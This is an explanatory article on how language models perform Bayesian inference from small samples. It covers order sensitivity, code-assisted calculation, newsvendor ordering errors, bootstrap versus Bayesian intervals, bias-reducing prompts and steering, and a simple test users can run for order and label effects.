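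Training can reduce the need to average a model's forecasts over different orderings of the data. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions. Its forecasts hardly changed across ten rearrangements of the same data, although its design did not guarantee this.

### Letting the model calculate

Writing out the counts helped the models that Li and colleagues tested give old coin flips the right weight. But counts alone aren't always enough, because the model also has to do the right calculation with them. The coin prompts in *BayesBench* included running totals, and the forecasts were still poor.

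In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to infer probabilities in a problem too complicated to solve exactly by hand. Without code, it set the problem up correctly and described a suitable method, but couldn't carry it out. With Python, it wrote a correct simulation and got an answer very close to the reference. The small difference was consistent with random variation in the simulations. This was only one problem, however, and an incorrect program could have produced an equally precise wrong answer.

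Liu and colleagues repeated the newsvendor task with the formula for the best order in the prompt, which helped some models much more than others. In the version below, they also raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that the seller was certain to make a profit. The table shows the average order minus the best order, in units.

| Model | Low cost, no formula | High cost, no formula | Low cost, formula | High cost, formula |
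|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −43 | +100 | −13 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | −49 | +94 | +1 | +1 |
| Llama 8B | −77 | +83 | −123 | +26 |

GPT-4o's errors fell from large to almost none. GPT-4 improved too, but it sometimes calculated an order and then changed it to reduce the supposed risk of unsold stock. Llama made arithmetic mistakes, and its error at the low cost grew. The range of demand also changed, so the formula may not explain all of the improvement. But when demand stayed between 1 and 300, GPT-4o also adopted the formula's answer straight away.

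The statistical method also matters. A model asked for a confidence interval might use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the estimate varies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested several kinds of bootstrap interval in simulations. With small samples, and even with around 50 observations, most kinds contained the true value less often than they should have.

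Bootstrap intervals can mislead when a sample of successes and failures is small. If a treatment works for all ten patients, every bootstrap sample also contains ten successes, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval runs from about 72% to almost 100%. For seven successes in ten, the simplest bootstrap interval runs from 40% to 100%, although the three failures prove that the rate isn't 100%. A user who asks a model for code to compute an interval should name a method suited to small samples, such as the Bayesian interval, or at least check which method the model chose.

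### Do warnings about bias help?

Telling a model to avoid bias has inconsistent results. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions against four groups of biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The instructions worked well against the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on questions of judgment, which included the neglect of base rates and the influence of irrelevant numbers. These questions are the closest in the set to inference from small samples, although none involves streaks.

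Other prompts have reduced particular errors. Zhao and colleagues designed one to encourage slower, more deliberate thinking in the newsvendor task. It reduced Qwen-2.5's pull towards average demand from 0.70 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no pull and 1 means always ordering the average. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, which made their answers slightly more rational. Adding further useful information to that instruction didn't reduce the biases.

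Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They measured the average difference in activity between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted that difference. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. But random changes worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit may not have come from targeting the bias itself. Steering against judgment biases also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other tests by 19 points, though Llama lost less than one point. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't use this method because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

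### What follows from the statistics alone?

Asking a model for a probability instead of a verdict is sensible even without an experiment to support it. The best answer to "Does the treatment usually work?" is yes after 7 successes in 10 and also after 700 in 1,000, so the answer doesn't show how much evidence there is. A single probability shows little more, since the ideal forecasts in the two cases are 0.67 and 0.70. It is better to ask also for an interval, or for the probability that the rate is above some level that matters to the decision.

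The model's numbers may still be wrong. Li and colleagues found that a small model's stated estimate may barely reflect the evidence. But numbers are easier to check than a verdict, because anyone can compare them with a standard calculation.

The prompt should also include where the data came from, because that determines whether their order matters. For example, if the results come from a machine that is wearing out, averaging over different orders would discard useful information.

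### A check that anyone can run

When order shouldn't matter, a user can measure a model's sensitivity to it directly. Here is a suitable prompt for ten results:

> A process has two possible results, A and B. Each result is independent, and the probabilities never change. The first ten results were A A A A A A A B B B. What is the probability that the next result is A? Answer with a number.

The user then moves the three Bs to other places, sending each version in a fresh conversation. Next, the user swaps the labels in the same sequences, giving seven Bs and three As, and asks about B. Neutral labels are best, because a model may have reasonable priors about "success" or "heads". The user also sends each version several times. If the answers to identical prompts vary, only a larger difference between versions points to an effect of order or labels.

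The table shows the answers of four simple predictors. The predictor that favours recent results uses a recency discount of γ = 0.8, and the one that favours A starts with three imaginary As and one imaginary B. The overconfident predictor raises the ideal odds to the fourth power.

| Predictor | AAAAAAABBB | ABAABAABAA | BBBAAAAAAA | BABBABBABB (asked about B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner with a uniform prior | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
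| Favours recent results | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Favours the label A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Overconfident | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the second row, forecasts differ by up to 30 points between orders, so the user could have got a very different answer by listing the same results in another order. Averaging this predictor's forecasts over all 120 possible orders gives 0.64, close to the ideal 0.67. Averaging the third predictor's forecasts over both sets of labels also gives 0.64.

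The overconfident predictor passes both tests perfectly, so the user should also compare the average answer with 0.67. Repeating the question doesn't add to the ten results. A hundred identical answers of 0.67 would show that the model is consistent, but the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.89.
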